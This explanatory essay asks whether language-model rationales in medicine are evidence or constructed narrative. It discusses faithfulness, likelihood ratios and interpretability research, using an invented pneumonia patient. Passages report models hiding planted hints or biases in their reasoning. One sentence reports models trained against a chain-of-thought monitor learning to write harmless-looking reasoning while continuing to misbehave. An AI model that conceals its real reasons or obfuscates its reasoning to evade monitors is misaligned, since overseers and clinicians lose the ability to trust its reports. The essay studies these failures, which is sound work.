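# Explanations Written by Language Models in Medicine: Evidence or Constructed Narrative?

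## What these explanations are, and what would make them evidence

Language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text continues. Hospitals are trying them out for paperwork, decision support and patient education. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the most widespread medical use may be informal, with people describing their symptoms to ChatGPT or a similar public system. In most of these uses the model gives an explanation as well as an answer. An explanation here means text in which the model gives reasons for an answer, summarises a patient's record or says what an image shows. A rationale is an explanation that gives reasons for one particular answer, such as a diagnosis. Researchers and clinicians disagree about whether such text is evidence, partly because they use the word "evidence"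 to ask different questions.

Take an invented patient, Mrs Brandt, aged 71, who comes to hospital with three days of fever and cough. Her record contains a temperature of 38.6 °C, a raised white cell count, crackling sounds at the base of the right lung, long-standing heart failure, a rash after penicillin in 2011, the words "never smoked", and a letter from her family doctor that ends "?pneumonia". A language model produces a summary of this record: "71-year-old woman with heart failure and three days of fever and cough." It also produces a rationale: "The likely diagnosis is pneumonia, given the fever, the raised white cell count and the crackles at the right base." A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, produces an account of her chest X-ray: "Consolidation in the right lower lobe, no fluid around the lungs." (Consolidation is lung tissue that has filled with fluid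 or pus where there should be air.)

Everything in the summary is true, but it could still harm her because it leaves out the rash, and doctors often treat pneumonia with a penicillin. An omission like this is as much a fault in a summary as a statement the source doesn't support.

### How a model comes to write a rationale

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It uses these numbers to compute the probability of every possible next token. It then adds one of the probable tokens to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. Predicting the next word remains the basic capability, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* (2026), an account for surgeons, although developers later train the models with reinforcement learning and people's preferences between answers.

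No separate routine in this loop looks up how the diagnosis came about and reports it. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that a model explaining itself has only the text so far and its own internal states to work from. They call the typical result a "post-hoc narrative", in contrast to a log of the computation. In Mrs Brandt's case, once the model has written "pneumonia, given", it will probably continue with what tends to follow such words in medical writing about a record like hers, which is the fever, the white cells and the crackles. If it had written "worsening heart failure" instead, it would have produced a fluent explanation for that too, citing the crackles and the long history of heart failure from the same record and leaving out the fever.

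Atakishiyev and colleagues report two real examples of such explanations. In October 2024 they gave ChatGPT a radiology report and asked whether the patient had Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. The model answered yes and listed the loss of folds and slight wall thickening near the end of the small bowel, along with a similar stretch higher up. In the other case, from Med-HALT, a test set for medical errors, GPT-3.5 answered a clinical question wrongly and explained its answer. Two cases from old models can't establish how often this happens. But *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers steered models towards wrong answers and the models still wrote detailed reasoning for those answers.

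Written reasons may affect a model's answer, but much depends on whether they come before or after it. A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The model computes the answer partly from that text, so the reasoning may well shape it. Reasons written after the answer cannot have produced it, though both may come from the same internal states. Even a chain of thought can rationalise an answer that the internal computation already favoured, as Barez and colleagues argue. So the mechanism explains why a convincing rationale is available for almost any answer, but not whether the reasons in a given rationale led to the answer.

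### True of the patient, true of the model, or a good argument

A reader can judge the model's rationale about Mrs Brandt in three ways. It has support if her record confirms the fever, the white cell count and the crackles. It is faithful to the degree that those findings actually produced the model's answer. It justifies the conclusion if the findings, supposing she has them, would make pneumonia probable.

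Each of these can hold without the other two. Suppose the model's answer came from the family doctor's "?pneumonia", so that deleting this one word would have changed it. A rationale that mentions only the fever and the white cell count is then true of Mrs Brandt but false of the model. It also justifies very little, since a urinary infection can produce both findings. Suppose instead that the model treats "never smoked" as "smoker", the error tips the answer towards pneumonia, and the rationale reads "pneumonia, because she smokes". This rationale is faithful to the model, but the record contradicts it, and smoking alone would be a poor reason for the diagnosis anyway. Finally, suppose the rationale reads "pneumonia, because her blood cultures grew pneumococcus", a bacterium that commonly causes the disease, but nobody took any blood cultures and the answer again came from the letter. Such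 a result would be excellent grounds for the diagnosis, but the rationale is false of both Mrs Brandt and the model.

Cases where support holds but faithfulness fails occur in practice. In one medical question that *Walk the Talk?* (2025) analyses, the patient's mental status on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other factor, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned the vital signs, which had less than a third as much effect.

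Researchers disagree about how much a rationale must disclose to count as faithful. Barez and colleagues require it to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combine, but not to verbalize every internal computation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a verbal explanation is compressed, so a missing factor may make it incomplete rather than false. On this account, a workable standard is enough detail for an outside observer to predict the same answer. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that perfect faithfulness will probably never be found and that researchers should measure faithfulness by degrees. That seems right, and it means that "unfaithful" covers everything from a rationale that omits a minor influence to one that has nothing to do with the answer.

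Faithfulness is also easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes explicit that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right. A doctor can check support against the record and use medical training to judge justification, but neither helps in judging faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation reflects its workings, they would not need the explanation. Human raters who call a rationale faithful are therefore rating its plausibility. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu's warning against the opposite confusion, equating a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the task. The correct argument does not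 depend on how any model reached its decision.

Justifications can also mislead, because true facts in a sensible order look like an argument. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) examined 14,922 explanations that models wrote for unusual events in people's personal sensor data. Claims that went beyond the data appeared with all three models and in all three datasets. One dataset, StudentLife, was risky because it was so easy to interpret. It offered many details that a model could build a story around, but no causal support for any of those stories. Hospital records contain, if anything, more such details.

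### Evidence as a ratio

Evidence for a claim is anything that should change how probable the claim is, because one would expect it less if the claim were false (or, for evidence against, less if it were true). How much it should change the probability depends on a ratio. For the claim that a model's answer is right, the likelihood ratio is

LR = P(text | answer right) / P(text | answer wrong)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting such a text when the answer is right, divided by the probability of getting it when the answer is wrong. If the ratio is 1, the text is not evidence, however well it reads. Philosophers call the underlying principle the law of likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* notes that the absolute size of either probability is irrelevant, which people tend to miss. Even if nearly all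 of a model's right answers come with a convincing rationale, we can't tell whether such a rationale is evidence until we know how often its wrong answers come with one.

Medicine already uses this ratio for diagnostic tests. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) gives the example of a population in which 10% of people have diabetes. A fasting blood sugar above a certain cut-off occurs in 60% of those with the disease and 5% of those without. The ratio is therefore 12, and a positive result raises the probability of diabetes from 10% to 57%.

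Here is the same calculation for a rationale, with invented figures. Suppose a model's diagnoses are right 70% of the time, and a convincing rationale accompanies 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 700 are right, and 630 of these have a convincing rationale. The other 300 are wrong, and 240 of these have one too. So of the 870 answers with a convincing rationale, 630 are right, or about 72%. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.80 = 1.125, and a convincing rationale should raise a reader's confidence in the diagnosis by only about two percentage points.

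A check that 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones pass would let through 665 right answers and 90 wrong ones. The ratio of the pass rates is about 3.2, and passing would raise confidence in an answer from 70% to 88%. Failing the check would also be much more informative than lacking a convincing rationale. Only 35 right answers would fail, against 210 wrong ones, so a failing answer would have a 14% chance of being right, compared with 54% for an answer without a convincing rationale.

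*Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough guide in which likelihood ratios between 1 and 2 indicate a minimal increase in the likelihood of disease, and ratios between 2 and 5 a small one. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* reports a research-based ratio of 2.6 for a positive chest X-ray in suspected pneumonia, but the estimates of practitioners in the study implied a median of 4.8. The invented check would therefore be slightly stronger evidence than a positive X-ray, which clinicians overrate. They probably overrate rationales too, but that would have to be tested separately.

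The ratio depends on the reader as well as the text. Wrong answers convince this reader 80% of the time. A specialist who was convinced by 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones would get a ratio of 3 from the same rationales. The ratio also depends on which claim the text is supposed to be evidence for. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting random content words in the input when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users of this system would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking explanations go with the right answers. The highlighting would be excellent evidence about whether the answer is right, but worthless as an account of how the system reached it. The usefulness of an explanation therefore doesn't show that it is faithful.

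Not everyone accepts the ratio as the measure of evidence. The classical school of statistics, which goes back to Fisher and to Neyman and Pearson, rejects the law of likelihood, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who stated the law in 1965, by 1972 doubted that a given ratio means the same strength of evidence in every application, a problem that Vieland (2016) takes up in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*. Neither objection affects the arithmetic above, because the 70% is a frequency and the rest is counting.

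### What doctors mean by evidence

In medicine, "evidence" also has a narrower sense. Evidence-based medicine is a movement that set out in the early 1990s to base clinical decisions on systematic research. Its founders' 1992 statement, quoted in *The need for a rationalist turn in evidence‐based medicine*, played down intuition, unsystematic experience and reasoning from disease mechanisms as sufficient grounds for a decision. The movement ranks kinds of evidence, with randomised controlled trials at the top and individual clinicians' unsystematic observations at the bottom. Those observations still have a place in the ranking. *The Ethic of Responsibility* cites a statement by Guyatt, one of the founders, and his colleagues that "any empirical observation constitutes potential evidence".

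Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) apply the narrower sense to language models in *Fast information and slow evidence in the large language models era*. They distinguish data, information, evidence and practice. In their example, photographs of the retina are data, a grader's reading of them is information, and long-term studies and trials of people with diabetes provide evidence that regular screening prevents loss of sight. They argue that what a model writes enters the clinic as information and becomes evidence only through appraisal, validation and judgement in context. Validation here means testing a system on patients or cases to measure how often it is right and whether its use helps.

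The two senses of evidence are more closely related than they seem. Mrs Brandt's rationale may be weak evidence in the likelihood sense and no evidence in the evidence-based sense. But nobody can know its likelihood ratio without the two percentages, and finding them takes the kind of systematic study that evidence-based medicine requires.

Calling the rationale a narrative doesn't settle much either, because a doctor's case history is also a narrative. The doctor selects a few events and arranges them to lead to a diagnosis, often one she had in mind before she began writing. But she examined the patient, and there is some reason to think her history would read differently if the patient's lungs had been clear. A constructed narrative, in the problematic sense, is a coherent account written to fit an answer or a set of facts, whose coherence does not show that it is true. If the model would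 have written an equally coherent rationale for a wrong answer, coherence has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

Researchers disagree about whether models' explanations count as evidence. Some, including Barez and colleagues writing about chains of thought, hold that such text is often a constructed narrative and that nobody should take it as an account of how the model reached its answer without further verification. Others reply that a clinician can check the reasons in a rationale against the record and medical knowledge, much as she would check a colleague's, wherever the rationale came from. Wu and colleagues come close to a third view, that an explanation is not evidence of how the model reached its answer or support for that answer until validation has shown how far people can rely on it.

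## The view that the explanation is a constructed narrative

Researchers can show that a rationale misstates what produced an answer only if they know what did produce it. The simplest way to know is to introduce the cause themselves. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the example multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the right option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the chains of thought contained detailed arguments for whichever option the model had picked, with no mention of the pattern.

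Also in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues changed the chain of thought rather than the question. In one example, they deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", and the model still gave 12 as the square root of 144. In another experiment, they added a mistake to the reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) remarks that a model that ignores the mistake and answers correctly is perhaps doing what its users would prefer. In that case, however, the written reasoning isn't what produced the answer.

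*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that used realistic questions instead of artificial ones with planted causes. Models leaned towards yes or towards no and wrote justifications that contradicted one another. A model that leans towards yes might argue in one conversation that drug A is safer than drug B, and in the next that B is safer than A. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports that a simple classifier reading the model's internal numbers can extract the final answer before the model has written any reasoning. This doesn't quite prove that the reasoning has no effect on the answer, since the classifier may be detecting an early leaning that could still change. But *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how models carry out multi-step reasoning, also concludes that chains of thought frequently rationalise answers rather than produce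 them.

How often models acknowledge a hint depends on the test. Chen and colleagues (2025) put an answer into the prompt ("the answer is C") and counted how often models acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a similar test, Chua and Evans found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's training in long reasoning. Barez and colleagues, who report these figures, accept that counting admissions can overstate unfaithfulness, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* warns. The models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Still, even the model with the highest rate failed to mention the hint in 41% of cases.

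### Four conditions for a faithful account

Barez and colleagues give four conditions that a chain of thought must meet for readers to treat it as an account of the model. Suppose a model writes this about Mrs Brandt before it answers: "She has a fever. The crackles are on the right only. Heart failure usually causes crackles on both sides, so an infection is more likely. Pneumonia."

*Causal relevance* means that each step affects the conclusion. If someone changes "She has a fever" to "She has no fever" and the model still concludes pneumonia, the step had no effect. *Causal dependence* means that the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning rather than from a hidden factor. The chain fails this condition if the family doctor's "?pneumonia" had already determined the answer, even if every sentence in the chain is true. *Completeness* requires the chain to disclose every critical cause,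 so the chain fails if the letter and the crackles both influenced the answer but it mentions only the crackles. *Soundness* requires the steps to meet the field's standards of good reasoning.

Soundness fits badly with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues concede that it is not a strict requirement, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would describe bad reasoning. Yet they later call all four conditions jointly necessary. The rationale "pneumonia, because she smokes" was faithful but a poor argument, so it seems better to base the case on the three causal conditions.

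Barez and colleagues sort the known failures into three patterns of differing severity. Rationalising a bias, as in Turpin's experiment, violates all three causal conditions, and they call it "actively misleading". In silent error correction, the model makes a mistake in a written step but still answers correctly. Their example is a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the long side is 16 cm, then uses the correct 13 cm to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the change. The written steps would give 33 cm, but the model answers 30 cm. In the third pattern, the model reaches the answer through a hidden shortcut, such as a memorised pattern, that the text leaves out. The written reasoning may then only be incomplete, or in their words "lossy, not false", and it can still be useful once somebody has validated it.

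A doctor could catch a silent correction by reading the explanation closely, because its steps contradict each other. Catching a rationalised bias requires running the model again with the hint removed or the options reordered, and researchers have since run such tests on medical questions. Only someone who can examine the model's internal computation will find a hidden shortcut.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

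Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported the best-known hidden shortcut. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes some of its answers. They built an approximate copy of the model from units that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and mapped how those units affect one another. To test this map, they suppressed the matching activity in the real model and checked whether its output changed as predicted.

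For 36 + 59, they found two parallel pathways. One approximated the sum: units for adding something near 57 fed into a unit for adding something near 36 to something near 60, giving a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits. The model had in effect memorised, as an entry in an addition table, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

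When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The tracing for this conversation again showed the approximate pathway and the last-digit pathway, not the schoolbook procedure. The model's explanation is a valid argument that 36 + 59 = 95, but it is wrong about how the model reached that answer.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model learns to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, where most people describe carrying. It learns to do sums through automatic adjustments to its internal weights, which no text describes. The example concerns reasons that the model wrote after its answer, although Barez and colleagues use it in a discussion of chains of thought. This order makes the example more relevant to Mrs Brandt's case, where the rationale also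 names the diagnosis before the findings.

The same tracing gave a more favourable result in a medical case. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain under the right ribs, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to suggest one further symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the findings pointed to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Units for pre-eclampsia had been active before the answer, although the prompt never used the word. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely suggestion changed to a loss of appetite, which fits a disease of the bile system, the other diagnosis it had represented internally. The rationale therefore named the diagnosis that had driven the answer, but it left out that the pregnancy had counted for far more than the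 pain or the liver enzymes.

In another, less clear case, a man of 45 had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model proposed asking about chest pain. It explained that chest pain could reveal an immediately life-threatening heart condition. The tracing showed units representing such a condition, but the symptoms in the prompt activated them only weakly. Any doctor would find the rationale sensible, but even by looking inside the model, the researchers couldn't tell whether the danger to life had played any part in its answer.

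These cases are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small fraction of what the model does. Their cases show that a medical rationale can name the diagnosis the model used, and that a correct explanation of how to do a sum can misdescribe how the model did it, but they can't show which is more common.

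### Parallel computation and sequential text

Barez and colleagues attribute the gap to the design of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer processes information in many components at once, while prose presents steps one at a time. For 24 ÷ 3, a model may retrieve the memorised answer, match the problem to an entry in the multiplication table for 8 and carry out the division, all at the same time. The chain of thought then describes only one of these routes. Much of the evidence comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B, but Barez and colleagues expect the mismatch to persist in larger ones because the basic architecture is the same.

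The routes are also redundant, so when researchers block one, another can take over. This would explain why deleting "144 = 12 × 12" didn't change the answer. It also makes that experiment harder to interpret, because if the model could reach 12 both by memory and by multiplication, the deletion would not change the answer even if multiplication had contributed in the original run.

Parallel computation is a good explanation for why models' rationales are incomplete, but a weaker one for why some are false, because a single sentence about many simultaneous processes can still identify the most important one, as the pre-eclampsia rationale did. The way models learn to explain themselves is probably a better explanation for the false ones. Ordinary training does not reward a model for describing its own computation correctly, and attempts to add such a reward have had mixed results. Tanneru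 and colleagues penalised inconsistencies during training, but on complex problems the models often went back to plausible explanations that had not caused the answer. Baker and colleagues found that rewarding models for chains of thought that satisfied a monitor taught them to write harmless-looking chains while they continued to misbehave.

### How much research relies on chains of thought

Suppose a system predicts lung cancer from a CT scan and writes out its reasoning steps, and a developer reads in one that the model misjudged the edge of a nodule. If the model was actually reacting to a mark left by the scanner, she will fix the wrong problem. Barez and colleagues tried to count how many papers depend on reading chains of thought this way. They collected 1,000 preprints from April 2024 to June 2025 that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chain of thought in the abstract.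 OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted the papers into five levels using extracts.

In 217 papers (21.7%), a method or a safety argument would fail if the chains were unfaithful. Another 15.2% presented chains to readers as explanations but did not depend on them. The share was higher in medicine, where 14 of 35 papers (40%) relied on chains as a true account of the model, compared with 14 of 37 on autonomous robots and 3 of 13 in law and finance. Barez and colleagues added automatic and manual checks for these three high-stakes fields.

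To check the labels for the whole set, they classified 100 randomly chosen papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two classifications agreed to within one level for 80 papers, but GPT-4o put 10 papers in the top two levels that the human annotator had placed lower. If the sample resembled the full set, GPT-4o would have put about 22 papers in those levels, so nearly half of them were doubtful. Most of the disputed papers used chains in their method, for instance as a training signal, without claiming that the chains explained anything. The 21.7% is therefore probably too high, unless GPT-4o also overlooked many papers that do make the claim. The medical figure had extra checks but is based on few papers. If five of the 14 papers were in the wrong class, it would drop to 26%. The count also measures what researchers assumed up to mid-2025, not how often medical rationales are unfaithful.

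### The authority of reasoned prose

A false account of the model does most harm when someone relies on it, and the wording of the account may encourage that reliance. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look like a person thinking through a problem. This resemblance alone doesn't make readers defer to the system, since they wouldn't trust most people to calculate a dose. They must also believe that the system judges better than they do, and machines' long-standing reputation for precision and objectivity encourages that belief. A reader who holds both beliefs may let the system's reasons replace her own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. In a study of earlier AI systems in children's medicine, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted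 known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

Lack and colleagues compare a model's rationale with a washing machine's prediction of when it will finish. The machine's owner soon learns how far to trust the prediction because she sees when the machine stops. Readers of a rationale have no such record of when it was right or wrong. Often they don't even see the chain of thought, only a summary by a smaller model or a status label such as "evaluating". Readers may also generalise too far. A system that detects pneumonia well on chest scans can seem to have broad diagnostic competence, especially if its language resembles a diagnostician's. It may still fail on rarer diseases or other groups of patients.

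Lack and colleagues propose a drastic remedy. They would let models keep producing chains of thought internally, where these improve accuracy and help with moderation, but they say people should stop asking models to explain themselves to users, and that AI literacy training should warn against doing so. Barez and colleagues would keep chains of thought for communication and monitoring, provided that nobody claims they explain the model without first testing whether they do.

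More faithful explanations would not satisfy Lack and colleagues, because a faithful account of a wrong answer may not lead anyone to reject it. A doctor who reads "Pneumonia, because she smokes" and checks the record will see that the model misread it, but a doctor who doesn't check will find the reason fairly believable. Lack and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment on the choice of antidepressants in which explanations made clinicians more likely to follow wrong recommendations, though it predates the use of language models to write such explanations. They add that medical judgement draws on many sources of information, so a model's output couldn't be its sole basis even if every rationale were faithful and every reader relied on it to the right degree.

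Their paper presents an argument, and it describes the evidence on general use of these systems as largely anecdotal. The proposed remedy also has a drawback that they don't weigh. Without the words "because she smokes", even the careful doctor would lose her clue that something had gone wrong. Experiments are needed to determine whether readers judge better with or without reasons.

### When the written reasoning does some of the work

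Barez and colleagues discuss several rival positions, some of them hard to dismiss. One is that chains of thought are necessary for difficult tasks. If a model can't solve a problem without intermediate steps, it has to use the steps it writes, so the text helps produce the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that faithfulness therefore needs to be assessed task by task. On this view, a chain is more likely to contribute to the answer for a patient with ten interacting findings than in an easy case like Mrs Brandt's.

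However, a problem's difficulty doesn't guarantee that the model used the steps it wrote down. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64, where tracing confirmed the intermediate step Claude had written. When Claude needed the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily compute, it claimed to have done a calculation, but tracing showed no evidence of one. When the researchers gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. So the written steps are informative only when the model can carry them out. Some of the benefit of writing at length may not come from the content. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after researchers added meaningless dots, and others in which models trained on corrupted reasoning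 did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning.

Researchers who use chains to monitor models make the more modest claim that an incomplete chain still helps if it sometimes reveals something suspicious. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the mention of an influence can be strong evidence that it played a part, while the lack of a mention is weak evidence that it didn't. If a chain about Mrs Brandt contains the words "the letter already suggests pneumonia", the doctor has learned something useful about the model, but if those words are missing, she can't conclude that the letter played no part.

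A third position is that a good explanation of a correct answer is valuable however the model produced it. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justify it from the textbook, which would still help a doctor verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues reply that this encourages too much trust and can hide systematic errors that become visible only when someone examines how the model actually reached its answer.

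Those who hold this view also doubt that larger models and better training will close the gap. Lanham and colleagues found less faithful explanations in larger models, and Barez and colleagues say that no evidence links training for performance with more faithful explanations. But the trend is unsettled, because the sources cited for this view include contrary findings. DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned the hints it had used far more often than DeepSeek-V3's did, and another cited study found that larger models gave more faithful explanations on ordinary questions. Anthropic reports that when tools are used to look inside the model, a person needs a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of only tens of words, while a patient's record can run to thousands.

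### Doctors also explain themselves afterwards

Perhaps it is unfair to expect a model's explanation to show how it reached its answer, since people's explanations often fail to do this. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson showed that people often give plausible but wrong explanations of their own decisions. In studies of patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected, the hemisphere that controls speech made up reasons for actions that the other hemisphere had started. Barez and colleagues describe both lines of work. Neither was about doctors making diagnoses, but there is no obvious reason why medical training would prevent the same error. A doctor who recognises pneumonia at a glance may well list the fever and the crackles afterwards because that is how doctors write notes.

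Barez and colleagues defend the higher standard for models partly because they consider it achievable. We can't freely inspect a doctor's thoughts, for legal and moral reasons, but we may inspect a model's computation. Judging by the speed Anthropic reports, such inspection is still too slow for this argument to apply today. They also argue that training can teach a model to keep its real objectives out of its text, whereas people normally receive no such training. This is a fair point about models in general, but it is hard to see what a diagnostic model would conceal.

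The more familiar replies concern training and accountability. Lack and colleagues note that patients have good grounds to trust a doctor's recommendation because of her education, her experience and the body of knowledge behind her. She is also answerable for it. *Explaining decisions without explainability?* (McCradden and Stedman, 2024) describes the legal test as what a doctor in a similar position with similar resources would have done. (McCradden also co-wrote the paper by Lack and colleagues, so the two sources are not independent.) In one of its examples, an AI tool predicts that two patients are equally ready to leave hospital, but one lives nearby and is well insured, while the other lives in a rural area, is underinsured and tends not to seek care. A court may expect the doctor to have taken that difference into account, whatever the tool predicted. McCradden and Stedman therefore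 want doctors to document their reasons thoroughly.

None of this shows that a doctor's stated reasons are faithful. The reasons in her notes could be entirely a rationalisation and still meet the legal test, which is whether her decision was reasonable given what she could have known. Training and accountability ensure that her reasons are good and that someone has to answer for them. If that is enough for doctors, faithfulness may matter less than Barez and colleagues suppose when a doctor checks the model's reasons and adopts them.

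A doctor's explanation and a model's differ most when someone questions them. A colleague who doubts Mrs Brandt's diagnosis can ask the doctor what she heard in the right lung, compare her answer with the nurse's notes, and ask her to listen again. The doctor remembers the examination and has a reputation to lose. A model will answer the same question fluently, but its answer is more text from the same process that produced the explanation. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method instead of the one it had used.

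For Mrs Brandt, it may make little difference whether the crackles produced the model's answer, as long as her doctor has confirmed them. But it matters for the next patient, because a doctor who believes that the model bases its answer on fever and crackles will trust it even when the referral letter contains a wrong guess.

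## The view that the explanation gives reasons a clinician can check

A doctor who asks a model for its reasons may want to know how it reached its answer, or she may want grounds for the answer that she can examine herself. Each purpose leads to a different argument that explanations count as evidence. If a model's explanations are unfaithful, that damages the first argument but not the second.

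### The Explanation View

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, defends the Explanation View, which holds that a clinician is justified in using the output of an opaque system only if she has an explanation that lets her understand why the system produced it. On the rival Validation View, the system only has to pass the kind of tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. Holm discusses medical AI in general and mostly has in mind heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most to a system. But the view applies equally to written rationales.

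Holm's argument rests on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together using the same information. In a case Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removing both breasts first. It lists the side effects but gives no reason for the ranking. The doctor can tell her patient that the system is usually right, but not why this operation should turn out better than the alternatives. Where a decision doesn't call for shared deliberation, Holm accepts that proven accuracy may be enough without an explanation.

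The view also requires doctors to select the evidence, judge its relevance and quality for the individual patient, and explain it to her. Holm argues that they can't do this responsibly with evidence they don't understand. They must also combine the system's output with what the patient values. Holm imagines a patient called Hannah who rejects a treatment because it would end an activity that matters greatly to her. Predictions about outcomes don't include how much she values that activity, so even a perfectly accurate system couldn't settle what she should do.

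One of the two criticisms Holm answers is that a heat map shows which area influenced a system's output but not which feature in that area mattered, so the doctor assumes it was the feature she would have looked for herself. Holm replies that developers can add text that names the feature. With a language model, this could make the problem worse, because the model will probably name the feature that medical writing usually names, which is also the one the doctor expected.

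The other criticism is that an explanation produced after the output may give reasons that had nothing to do with that output. Holm compares such explanations to the ideal gas law, which describes no real gas exactly but still helps people understand how gases behave. The comparison sets a high standard, because physicists know roughly when the gas law fails and can use it to predict what happens when a gas is heated. A comparable rationale would let a doctor predict how the model's answer would change if the record were different. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes an imagined clinic where a user called Dana asks a model what would happen if only the troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood) changed. The model answers that it depends on the overall picture, which gives her no prediction to test. Holm accepts that explanations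 do not yet meet the standard of tested scientific models, but thinks it is premature to assume that they never will.

Evidence of unfaithfulness therefore counts against relying on today's rationales in the way Holm describes. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tested models on 150 medical exam questions, reports that explanations were often less faithful when the answer was correct. A doctor who accepts a correct answer because of an unfaithful explanation does not understand why the model gave that answer, so she isn't justified in using it under Holm's condition.

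However, the woman with breast cancer needs to know why the operation might be better for her, and she may not need to know why the system ranked it first. If she carries an inherited mutation that makes a new cancer in the other breast more likely, that is a reason to consider the operation whether or not the mutation influenced the ranking. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues similarly while defending a requirement of explainability. In Buijsman's view, people must be able to explain the decision, and with the right division of labour they can do so without explaining the opaque system that helped them.

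### The argument from checkable premises

An argument consists of a claim and the premises that support it. Bigi (2025), in *Argumentative discourse in clinical dialogues*, compares telling someone to eat vegetables because they provide vitamins with telling them to do it "because I say so." The listener can examine the reason about vitamins, which is just as good coming from a stranger, while "because I say so" is only as strong as the speaker's authority.

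Doctors often give patients reasons that can be checked. In a consultation that Bigi analyses, a diabetes specialist tells a patient that treatment consists of physical activity, diet and drugs, and that her drug dose is already very high. The specialist concludes that they should work on activity and diet. The patient could dispute either premise, and she does bargain over how to act on the conclusion. They agree on three months at the gym and no sweets, though she can still eat fruit.

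If a model's rationale reads "The potassium is 6.1, which can disturb the heart's rhythm, so she needs treatment today", the doctor can look up the potassium and judge whether the conclusion follows, as she would with a colleague's letter. But she can also take a colleague's "I heard crackles" on trust because the colleague examined the patient, which the model did not do. Strictly speaking, the evidence is the potassium level. The text leads the doctor to it and connects it to a conclusion, which can help a lot when the record is thousands of words long.

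*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) explains why the origin of a justification need not matter by distinguishing motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Even if an American appeal judge suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, simply favours the police, she reviews the reasons he gave, not his motives. A justification written after the decision can therefore be a good one.

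The comparison with an appeal is slightly too favorable to the model, because an appeal judge usually takes the facts from a court that has heard the witnesses, while the doctor has to establish the facts herself before she considers the inference. Babic and colleagues also treat justification as something people do, and they leave open whether anyone should automate it. But a doctor who has confirmed the premises and accepted the inference can give the justification as her own.

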